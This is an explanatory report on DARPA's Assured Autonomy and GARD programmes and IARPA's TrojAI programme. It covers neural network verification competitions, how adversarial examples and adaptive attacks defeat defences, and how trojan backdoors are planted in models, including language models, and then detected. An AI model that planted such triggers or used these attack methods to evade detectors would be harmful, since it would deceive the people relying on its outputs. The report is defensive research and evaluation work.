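Some of the tools, or their predecessors, predate the programme. Marabou's predecessor, Reluplex, came out in 2017. The portal also includes KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physical motion, and Copilot, a language for writing monitors. Both were several years old by 2018. DARPA can take credit only for extending and combining such tools.

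The programme's tools portal ran on CPS-VO, an existing online platform for researchers, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) page. Visitors could try many of the tools through a web interface, without installing them, and find documentation, example problems and video demonstrations. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also mentions a planned release through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was the Pentagon's AI office at the time.

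NNV has the clearest record of upkeep in 2026. Its developers released a third major version, which covers video, networks that work on graphs, and fairness tests. They also released a Python successor, n2v, partly because NNV needs MATLAB, a commercial program, and many AI researchers work in Python. Both tools entered that year's international verification competition. Marabou did not enter, though the competition still used a set of test problems from its developers. Scenic would not be expected to enter because it describes scenes and does not verify networks.

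### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) dates its founding to 2020, though the competition's website gives 2019. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in a second track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 there were 11 teams and 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the main track and six in the second.

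The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty is heavy because a verifier is itself software and can have bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, which did so once.

The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The results for α,β-CROWN show that size is only part of the difficulty:

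| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a small drone stable | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| ViT | Classifies images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

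The ACAS Xu benchmark is the best measure of progress because its properties come from the original Reluplex work. In that work, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and NNV solved 177.

The VGGNet16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. There are only 18 problems, and some allow a change to only one pixel. The network's 138 million parameters are also only about a fiftieth of the number in a seven-billion-parameter language model. The vision transformers were far smaller but harder to verify, since they use more complicated functions than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

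Verification can also require a less accurate network. One benchmark in 2026 used image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, had trained to be easier to verify. The network most resistant to small changes in an image classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change within a set limit would alter the answer. When the limit was four times as large, the best figures were 57.7 per cent classified correctly and 35.5 per cent also verified, from two different networks. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

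It is fairer to credit Assured Autonomy with helping to build the community behind the competition than with producing the competition itself. The programme's briefing lists the competition among its results, along with workshops and an "established community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety". Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, whose group develops NNV, helped to organise the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Collins contributed a benchmark. But α,β-CROWN comes from other universities and is not on the portal's list, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, is French. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026. In their acknowledgements, the organisers name a later DARPA programme, ANSR, but not Assured Autonomy.

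The verifier Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition with 2,278.6 points, behind the winner's 2,344.0 and well ahead of NNV's 1,149.5. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. One of them, Stanley Bak, had already written a verifier by hand and helped run the competition, so he knew what to ask for and how to check the result. If others can repeat this, a verifier's code may become easier to replace than the benchmarks and the expertise.

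### The missing route into engineering practice

A proof about a network is of little use to an official deciding whether to buy a vehicle unless the official knows where it fits in the decision. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) make this criticism of the field in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They agree that Assured Autonomy advanced formal methods and run-time monitoring, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers coordinate to work out how such methods fit into systems engineering, the process that takes a system from its requirements through design and testing to maintenance.

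Ellis and colleagues sorted recent research by the stage of a system's life it could help with. They found that most of it applied to development, and less to acquisition, when a buyer tests the system, or to sustainment, when operators keep it working. They judged this by counting the references under each stage, which is a rough measure, and they call the mapping preliminary. One of them, Maggie Wigness, works at the Army Research Laboratory, so the criticism comes partly from within the organisation that would use the tools. Some of the programme's work does help with sustainment, and they cite Boeing's monitoring research as an example.

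Darren Cofer of Collins, who worked on the programme, came close to replying to Ellis and colleagues in a 2023 talk, although he was not answering them directly. The route he describes is aircraft certification. Under existing rules, developers trace each piece of software to a requirement and run tests until they have exercised all the code, partly to show that it does nothing unintended. This does not work for a neural network, because its individual weights do not correspond to requirements and a few tests can exercise all of its code without revealing how it will behave on new inputs.

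Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report in April 2023 proposing formal methods to meet some of the agency's objectives for machine learning. Their test case was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. The same application is now a VNN-COMP benchmark, and in 2026 seven tools, including NNV, solved all 62 of its problems. An industry committee was also drafting a certification process that requires developers to show how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs and small disturbances. Cofer named Marabou and NNV among the tools that could supply this evidence.

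Cofer thought developers could start with networks whose failure would do little harm, or with simple ones that take a few well-defined numbers as inputs. He believed the evidence for simple networks could satisfy even the highest level of aviation assurance. Complex networks, such as those that interpret images, could not yet meet the objectives. The taxiing network is one of these, so its safety case relied on monitors. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) likewise calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certification until engineers can prove the properties of neural network controllers.

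Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated experimental learned taxiing systems and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan. The demonstration was part of a joint project with the regulator EASA to establish what the rules for safety-related AI should require.

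## GARD, DARPA's programme on defences against deceptive inputs

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an opponent alters on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. In Assured Autonomy, the main danger to a learned component was an unfamiliar situation, such as a taxiway at a different time of day. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a well-known adversarial example in which alterations to a stop sign made a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit; a person would easily have recognised the sign.

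### What DARPA announced in 2019

DARPA announced the programme in February 2019 under its first manager, Hava Siegelmann. Its three aims were theory, general defences and realistic tests. General defences were the most ambitious aim, because existing defences tended to fail against any attack their designers had not planned for. Siegelmann took as her model the immune system, which fights off an attack and responds better to the next one.

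In its call for proposals, DARPA acknowledged that researchers were growing pessimistic, because defences seemed harder to design than attacks and recent theory suggested that deep neural networks might always be open to attack. Most researchers studied altered digital images, but the call also covered stickers on real street signs, deceptive sound and video, and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. DARPA planned at least one physical-world test in each phase. It excluded attacks on military systems and the theft of private data from models.

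DARPA also set targets for a second score besides the Defense Figure of Merit. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense compares a new defence with an existing one:

(M − P) / (B − P)

M and P are defined as before, and B is the model's accuracy under attack with the existing defence. For still images, the targets were 1.3, 2 and 3 in the three phases, so by the final phase a GARD defence had to restore three times as much accuracy as the existing one. For sound and video, the final target was 100.

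### How an adversarial example works

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has three inputs with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above 0. For the inputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is:

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.08

The classifier correctly outputs "stop sign", by a margin of 0.08. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, they can lower the two inputs with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, which gives 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The score becomes 0.15 − 0.21 + 0.04 = −0.02, and the output flips. The attacker can move the score by at most the limit multiplied by the total size of the weights, 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1, which is enough to overturn any decision with a smaller margin.

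Image models are more vulnerable because they take so many inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. If every weight has a size of 0.01, changing each input by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still be easy to deceive.

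A neural network is not linear, but an attacker who knows its internals can calculate its gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input. In projected gradient descent, a standard attack, the attacker moves every input slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within the limit. Attackers who cannot see inside a model can send it many queries, or prepare the example on a similar model, since the same example often fools both.

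Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a stated limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Testers normally estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model, so the true figure may be lower if they missed a better attack.

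### Why defences kept failing

Many defences stopped the attacks their designers tried without making the model any safer. Suppose the linear classifier's owner rounds every input to one decimal place before calculating the score. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing a direction, and send the same inputs as before (0.3, 0.7 and 0.2). Rounding leaves them unchanged, so the classifier still gets the wrong answer.

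An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen published defences. For each defence, the researchers read the paper for possible weaknesses, studied the source code and built an attack based on what they found. They got around all thirteen and reported every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick out the easy ones afterwards.

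Peer review did not reliably catch these failures either. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that cut accuracy to 0 per cent for a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, much more than the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

A shared test can expose weak defences but still overrate others. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about early 2024. Four published defences in the table had a robust accuracy below 2 per cent, hardly better than no defence. Another, from 2021, scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 64.20 per cent when testers also used adversarial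 examples made on the model it was based on.

Evaluation had therefore become a research problem in its own right, and GARD's public products were mostly about testing. DARPA (2021) released four of them that December: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Armory, APRICOT and a set of training materials from Google. Bruce Draper, who was managing GARD by then, compared the approach to cryptography, where designs improve because anyone can try to break them.

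GARD's rules partly conflicted with this aim. DARPA relied on published attacks and told performers not to invent new ones, though its testing contractor could adapt the published attacks to each scenario. A new defence might therefore pass only because nobody had yet published an attack that would defeat it.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM created the Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, before GARD existed. Muppidi (2018) announced it for IBM in April 2018, ten months before DARPA's call. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which was updated in November 2019, lists 18 attacks and nine defences. DARPA expected GARD's work to begin in December 2019.

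A test with the Toolbox has four steps:

1. The user wraps the model in a piece of code that gives every model the same commands, whichever machine-learning software it was built with.
2. The user chooses an attack and a limit. Some attacks need the model's gradients, while others need only its answers.
3. The Toolbox alters the test inputs.
4. The user runs the model on the original and altered inputs and compares its accuracy. To test a defence, the user adds it to the wrapper and repeats the attack.

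DARPA acknowledges that the Toolbox began outside the programme. Draper claimed that GARD "made it better", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. The programme can take credit only for some of the Toolbox's later growth.

The Toolbox had almost 300 stars on GitHub in 2018, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. It had more than 1,700 in 2020 and about 6,000 in June 2026. Users give stars to software they like or want to follow. Stars are a weak measure of use, but they show that interest continued after GARD ended. IBM gave the Toolbox to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in July 2020. The Linux Foundation lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules.

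Not all of the new features fit GARD's aims. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes a 2020 release that added support for object detection and speech recognition, both of which GARD needed. The release also added attacks that steal a model or extract private information about its training data, and DARPA had excluded such attacks from the programme. In its published example, IBM tested whether an attacker could tell which people's records a model had been trained on, and found that two privacy methods made this harder with little loss of accuracy. IBM probably had its own reasons for much of this work, since its business customers have to protect personal data.

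In 2026 the Toolbox is still usable, but releases have slowed. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* shows that version 1.20.0, from 2025, added support for newer object detectors and dropped two old machine-learning frameworks. A minor update, 1.20.1, came out around the middle of that year and was still the latest version in June 2026. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a code change on 12 December 2025, so work had not stopped altogether.

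Versions of the Toolbox up to and including 1.20.1 also have a security flaw, which Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. One component loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so an attacker could hide harmful code in a file that a tester opens to check the model.

### Armory

Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor, built Armory for GARD. The Toolbox supplies the attacks and defences, and Armory supplies everything else needed to make a test repeatable. Without it, two laboratories could get different results for the same defence because they prepared the data differently or used different software versions.

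Armory runs each test inside a container, a package that holds the software and its settings together. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* reproduces the instructions:

1. The user writes or downloads a configuration file that describes the test.
2. A single command starts the container, on the user's computer or in the cloud.
3. Armory brings in the model, dataset and test script, either from its own examples or from outside.
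4. It runs the chosen scenario, which specifies the kind of attack the defence has to withstand, and measures how robust the defence is.
5. It saves the results and removes the container.

Every attack and defence follows the Toolbox's format, so a user can replace one without changing the rest of the test. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, supplied datasets and scenarios. The instructions include baseline models but no scores for the GARD teams' defences, so outsiders can rerun a scenario more easily than they can find out which teams did well in it.

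Armory was an active project while it was funded, and its 27 contributors made 2,030 recorded changes to the code. The last change was on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the final release fixed a narrow bug in the poisoning tests. By 2025 the main package had about 230 downloads a month, and 73 reported issues were still open.

A notice now reserves this version for teams working on GARD and directs everyone else to armory-library, a successor that Two Six Technologies developed with money from DARPA and the Pentagon's JATIC programme. Anyone who wants to repeat a GARD test exactly may still need the old version, which nobody maintains. Armory-library is designed for people building their own tests.

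### APRICOT

An attacker usually cannot edit the image inside someone else's camera, but can put a printed pattern in the camera's view. APRICOT is a set of 1,011 photographs of such patterns, called adversarial patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and their MITRE colleagues (2019) describe it as the first public dataset of its kind.

The patches make an object detector report something that is not there. The MITRE team chose ten kinds of object, including apples, people and suitcases. For each kind, they made one round and one square patch to fool each of three detectors, 60 patches in all. To make the patches work from different positions, they optimised each one over many random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. They printed the patches about 25 centimetres across, and 20 volunteers photographed them in public places with their phones.

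The scoring rules separate the effect of a patch from the detector's ordinary mistakes. A detection counts if it overlaps the patch sufficiently, has a confidence above 0.30 and is no more than twice the size of the patch. The size rule excludes, for example, a correctly detected bench with a patch on it. The researchers also inserted the patches digitally into ordinary pictures for comparison. The table shows how often the patches produced a false detection:

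| Detector | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

Patches were clearly less effective in the photographs, partly because they were smaller and not only because of printing and lighting. Larger patches work better, and the digital ones covered between 5 and 25 per cent of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2 per cent. Among patches designed for Faster R-CNN that covered less than a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the intended object in 15 per cent of photographs and only 7 per cent of digital images.

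Braunegg and colleagues also tried several ways of detecting the patches. The best detector, trained on pictures with digitally added patches, had an average precision of 0.94 out of 1 under a lenient rule for overlap. A version trained on patches of random noise performed almost identically, so both may just have learned to find colourful, busy shapes. The researchers warn that an attacker could make patches that look more like natural scenes.

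APRICOT also has the weakness of any fixed attack, because a patch in a photograph cannot change in response to a new defence. A defence that scores well works against these 60 patches, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to design a new patch that defeats it.

Like the Toolbox, APRICOT seems to have begun before GARD. The volunteers took the photographs in the summer of 2019, several months before DARPA planned to start the programme, and the paper's acknowledgements do not mention DARPA. MITRE may have been preparing for GARD's tests, but given the dates, the programme probably does not deserve all the credit for APRICOT.

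The dataset was still available from MITRE's *APRICOT* in June 2026, but its patches were designed to fool three particular detectors, which newer ones may replace.

### Google's self-study material

Google Research contributed a collection of defences that do not work, which DARPA calls "test dummies". Each represents a common idea in the field. Learners try to evaluate a dummy properly and find out why it fails. This gives them practice in the reasoning that adaptive attacks require, which a library of ready-made attacks cannot provide.

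The material is for training and does not produce scores of its own. DARPA has not published results showing whether people who used it became better at evaluating defences. *GARD*, DARPA's web page for the programme, still recommends the collection but gives no version or revision date. The exercises should remain useful as long as researchers make the same mistakes, even if the code needs repairs to run.

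### How good the defences were

In March 2024, as GARD was ending, Matt Turek said that the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both altered sensor data and physical attacks such as stickers. Turek, who had managed XAI, was by then deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported his remark and that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025.

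For altered digital images, the claim is reasonable if "state of the art" means the best available. *Robust Principles* (2023) was the leading CIFAR-10 entry around early 2024, with a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent. Jason Martin, whom Converge Digest identifies as Intel's principal investigator for GARD, co-wrote it. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of GARD's teams, as Intel announced in April 2020.

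The lead was very small, however. The second-placed entry scored 70.69 per cent, and both relied on 50 million synthetic training images. *Robust Principles* contributed rules for designing the network itself. These typically added 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and added 4 to 9 points on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

Even the best available defence was not good enough to rely on. Its robust accuracy was 71.07 per cent, so an attacker could still make the model get about 29 images in 100 wrong, compared with about 7 without an attack. This was a gradual improvement on the standard defence of 2018, which had a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent.

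DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit gives a rough idea of how far the field still had to go. On the same leaderboard, an undefended model classified 94.78 per cent of images correctly in normal use and none under attack. The leader's robust accuracy was 71.07 per cent, so its Figure of Merit was 71.07 / 94.78 = 0.75. That is just above GARD's Phase 2 target of 0.7 but well short of the final target of 0.95, which would require a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

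On the other score, the leader improved on the 2018 defence by a factor of 1.6 (71.07 / 44.04), below the Phase 2 target of 2. The final target of 3 is impossible on CIFAR-10 because it would require a robust accuracy of 132 per cent. DARPA intended its targets for GARD's own scenarios, with larger datasets, so these calculations do not show whether any team met them.

The published figures had improved only a little by July 2026, when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The best defended model on each dataset had the following results:

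| Dataset | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 record had risen by about four points since early 2024, but the leaderboard listed no models newer than 2024. Researchers may have run out of improvements or lost interest in datasets that had not changed for years.

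Defended models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A buyer would therefore get partial protection but more everyday errors. The Defense Figure of Merit does not include this loss of accuracy, because it measures a defended model only while it is under attack.

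The leaderboard also covers much less than DARPA intended GARD to cover. All the attacks behind these figures make small changes to digital images, whereas DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack, including poisoned data and altered objects. Turek's claim included physical attacks, but DefenseScoop's report gives no figures for them.

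## TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden behaviour in trained models

TrojAI dealt with attackers who plant a trojan in the model itself, during training or before a user downloads it, rather than those who alter a model's inputs, which GARD covered.

IARPA briefed possible bidders in February 2019, published its call for proposals on 2 May and accepted them until 25 July. Work began in 2020. At first the performers only had to write software that could detect whether a finished model contained a trojan. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and included removing trojans. Removal avoids the waste of discarding a large, expensive model because it contains a trojan. Reese and colleagues also credit theoretical work from that year with suggesting that removal might be practical where perfect detection was not.

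The performers finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

### What a trojan is

Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, give the example of a model that reads traffic signs. It recognises stop signs correctly except those with a yellow square on them, which it classifies as speed limit signs. Someone could then make a self-driving car go through a junction without stopping by putting a yellow sticky note on the stop sign. An accuracy test would miss this unless the test pictures included a stop sign with a yellow square.

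A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker deliberately puts into a model. The attacker can do this by tampering with the training data or by editing the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Adversarial examples can look much the same from outside, but they exploit weaknesses that nobody put there. TrojAI's designers assumed that the buyer has the finished model but cannot inspect its training, as is usual for someone who downloads a model from a public website.

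TrojAI's testers used coloured shapes, colour filters over a whole picture, and words or short phrases in text as triggers. Some triggers worked only on one kind of object or in one part of the picture, so a person who found the right shape by chance might still see nothing unusual. A trigger might make a compromised object detector stop reporting one particular zebra in a herd, or make a compromised language model answer in a condescending tone.

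### Two ways of finding a trojan

The performers settled on two main methods of detection. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. A team at the University of California, San Diego, used a simple version for classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has a separate set of weights for each possible answer. A trojan that makes the classifier give the same wrong answer to every input has to make that answer fit a wide range of inputs, which tends to raise the sum of that answer's weights.

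The San Diego team looked for an unusually high total with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the highest value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose a model has five possible answers, with weight totals of 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4 and 7.9. The result is:

(7.9 − 4.4) / (7.9 − 4.0) = 3.5 / 3.9 = 0.90

For five values, statisticians commonly treat a result above 0.71 as an outlier, so the fifth answer would be suspect.

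Other teams calculated many statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, and trained a classifier on them using models they knew to be clean or compromised. Checking a model is quick once the classifier exists, but training the classifier requires a good collection of similar models. The method also works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread changes thinly over many weights. A positive result gives the buyer only a probability that the model is compromised and does not identify the trigger.

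Trigger inversion works backwards from the trojan's effect. For an image classifier, the software typically takes these steps:

1. It picks a possible target, such as "speed limit sign".
2. It starts with an arbitrary patch and adds it to a set of ordinary pictures.
3. It uses the model's gradients to adjust the patch until the model gives the target answer for most of the pictures.
4. It repeats the search for other answers. If a small patch works very reliably for one of them, the model is suspect.

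The buyer gets a patch that a person can try out, which is better evidence than a probability. But the search takes a lot of computing, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, which isn't true of a colour filter over the whole picture.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words cannot change gradually as colours can. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts avoided this problem with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a language model to produce a fixed passage, the model gives each next word an unusually high probability once it has the first. BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether a passage follows with high probability. Because it needs a fixed passage to find, it is not obviously suited to detecting a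 trojan that only changes the model's tone.

### How the testers built the models

TrojAI needed thousands of models whose history was known for certain. The testers trained 19,264 of them, about half with trojans. They ranged from models with a few layers to language models with nine billion parameters.

Most rounds used three sets of models. The training set went to performers and was also public. The test set stayed hidden on NIST's computers because IARPA wanted automatic detectors, and teams might have examined the models by hand if they had received them. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. NIST used a hidden holdout set to check whether teams had adapted to the test set through repeated attempts.

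Clean models were difficult to produce because a badly trained model that keeps mistaking one sign for another looks much like a model with a trojan. The testers therefore trained the models to be accurate and, within reason, to resist adversarial examples. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

The training sets shrank from 1,000 models in June 2020 to 12 in April 2024, in the first language-model round. This was partly deliberate, since a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of similar models for comparison. But the test set for that round also had only 12 models, so its scores are much weaker evidence than those from 2020.

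### How NIST scored the detectors

Each detector estimated the probability, p, that a model was compromised. NIST at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, for which lower scores are better. The penalty is −ln(p) for a compromised model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, and the score is the average penalty over all the models.

If a model is compromised, a detector that gives a 0.9 probability of compromise receives a penalty of −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The penalty is 0.693 for an answer of 0.5 and 4.6 for an answer of 0.01, so one confident mistake adds as much as about 44 correct answers of 0.9. The pass mark for the first round was 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5.

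The trouble with this measure was that a detector could separate the two groups well and still fail. Suppose it gives two compromised models 0.4 and 0.3, and two clean ones 0.2 and 0.1. Anyone who drew the line at 0.25 would get all four right, but the cross-entropy is:

(0.916 + 1.204 + 0.223 + 0.105) / 4 = 0.612

That is far above the pass mark. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers, so that a single mistake would not ruin their score.

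NIST therefore gave more weight to ROC-AUC, which it had already been publishing. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector in the example scores 1. One real entry from August 2020 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 6.19, about nine times what a detector would get by giving every model a probability of 0.5.

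ROC-AUC is a fairer measure of whether a method has found a real signal, but it doesn't provide a threshold for flagging a model. A buyer with only one model to check needs that threshold because they have no other models to rank it against.

Trojans are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in TrojAI's tests. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are compromised, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

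### Results from the rounds

In the first round, on image classifiers, four teams passed on the test set. NIST then ran their detectors on the 100 holdout models, and two teams passed again. The best entry had a cross-entropy of 0.225 and a ROC-AUC of 0.971, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). The other passing entry had a cross-entropy of 0.281, and the two that failed had 0.399 and 0.414.

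For several later rounds, Reese and colleagues give ROC-AUC results for both methods. The weight-analysis figures in this table come from the International Computer Science Institute, and the trigger-inversion figures from Purdue for object detection and SRI International for the rest:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
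| Game playing, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game playing, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis did almost as well as trigger inversion in three of the five rounds, and it is usually much quicker. In the Android round, it took about 12 minutes to evaluate all the models. Object detection was the exception. The software extracted so many statistics that it ran for 34 hours, and it scored only 0.75. Neither method did well on network traffic.

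NIST tested how far detectors had overfitted to a single round by running those from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. A team led by Arm, the chip designer, did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. The team that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round's models and reasonably on the third's. The test was easy because all the models were image classifiers. Moving a method from images to text took the teams substantial extra work.

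NIST also found signs that some detectors had memorised their training models. In the fourth round, three early entries from the team that included Purdue did very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. But scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so teams did not seem to have learned much about the hidden models from repeated attempts. NIST's *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, warns that scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

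### Weaker trojans in language models

Several detectors, including BAIT, got perfect scores in the language-model round of April 2024. Every trojan in that round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to know what would happen with trojans that failed more often, since these could still be useful to an attacker who can try them repeatedly.

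The researchers took the four leading detectors, each with a ROC-AUC of 1.0, and ran them on language models that NIST had trained but left out of the round. Their performance varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Only 12 of the models had weaker trojans, so a few errors could change a score considerably. Even so, a perfect score in the original round clearly did not guarantee that a detector would catch a less reliable trojan.

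Weaker trojans were not always harder to find. In a similar experiment on models from a question-answering round, ROC-AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05, although most of these trojans worked far less reliably than those in the official test.

The institute also examined what happens inside a language model when a trojan is active, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. The researchers took the difference between the average values recorded when a trojan was active and when it was not. They could then classify a new input by how far its values lay in the direction of that difference.

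The researchers tested this on trojans in 40 models. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the models were trained to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear at any later point. In most cases the signal was strong by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. These figures are slightly high because the researchers used the best layer for each trojan.

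A probe also serves a different purpose from TrojAI's detectors. The researchers needed examples of the trojan in action to train a probe, so they had to know the trigger already, which a buyer with an unfamiliar model does not. Probes might help engineers watch for a trojan they have already found, or understand how it works.

### Natural trojans

False alarms led the testers to study the unreliable shortcuts that models without trojans can learn. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory call such weaknesses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended them. In their example, a model that sorts aerial photographs associates football pitches with schools, so an opponent could build a pitch to disguise a military base.

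To find candidates, the researchers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to teach a model to resist them. A defence against the attacks GARD studied may therefore make a clean model look more like a compromised one. But the pattern did not appear in every round, and the researchers did not show that the training caused the false alarms.

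They also tested whether clean models had weaknesses as serious as planted trojans. Using traffic-sign classifiers from the eleventh round, they designed small patches to make each model misread a sign. Some of the patches for compromised models turned out to be rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding those, no patch of the same size and position as a real trigger worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time.

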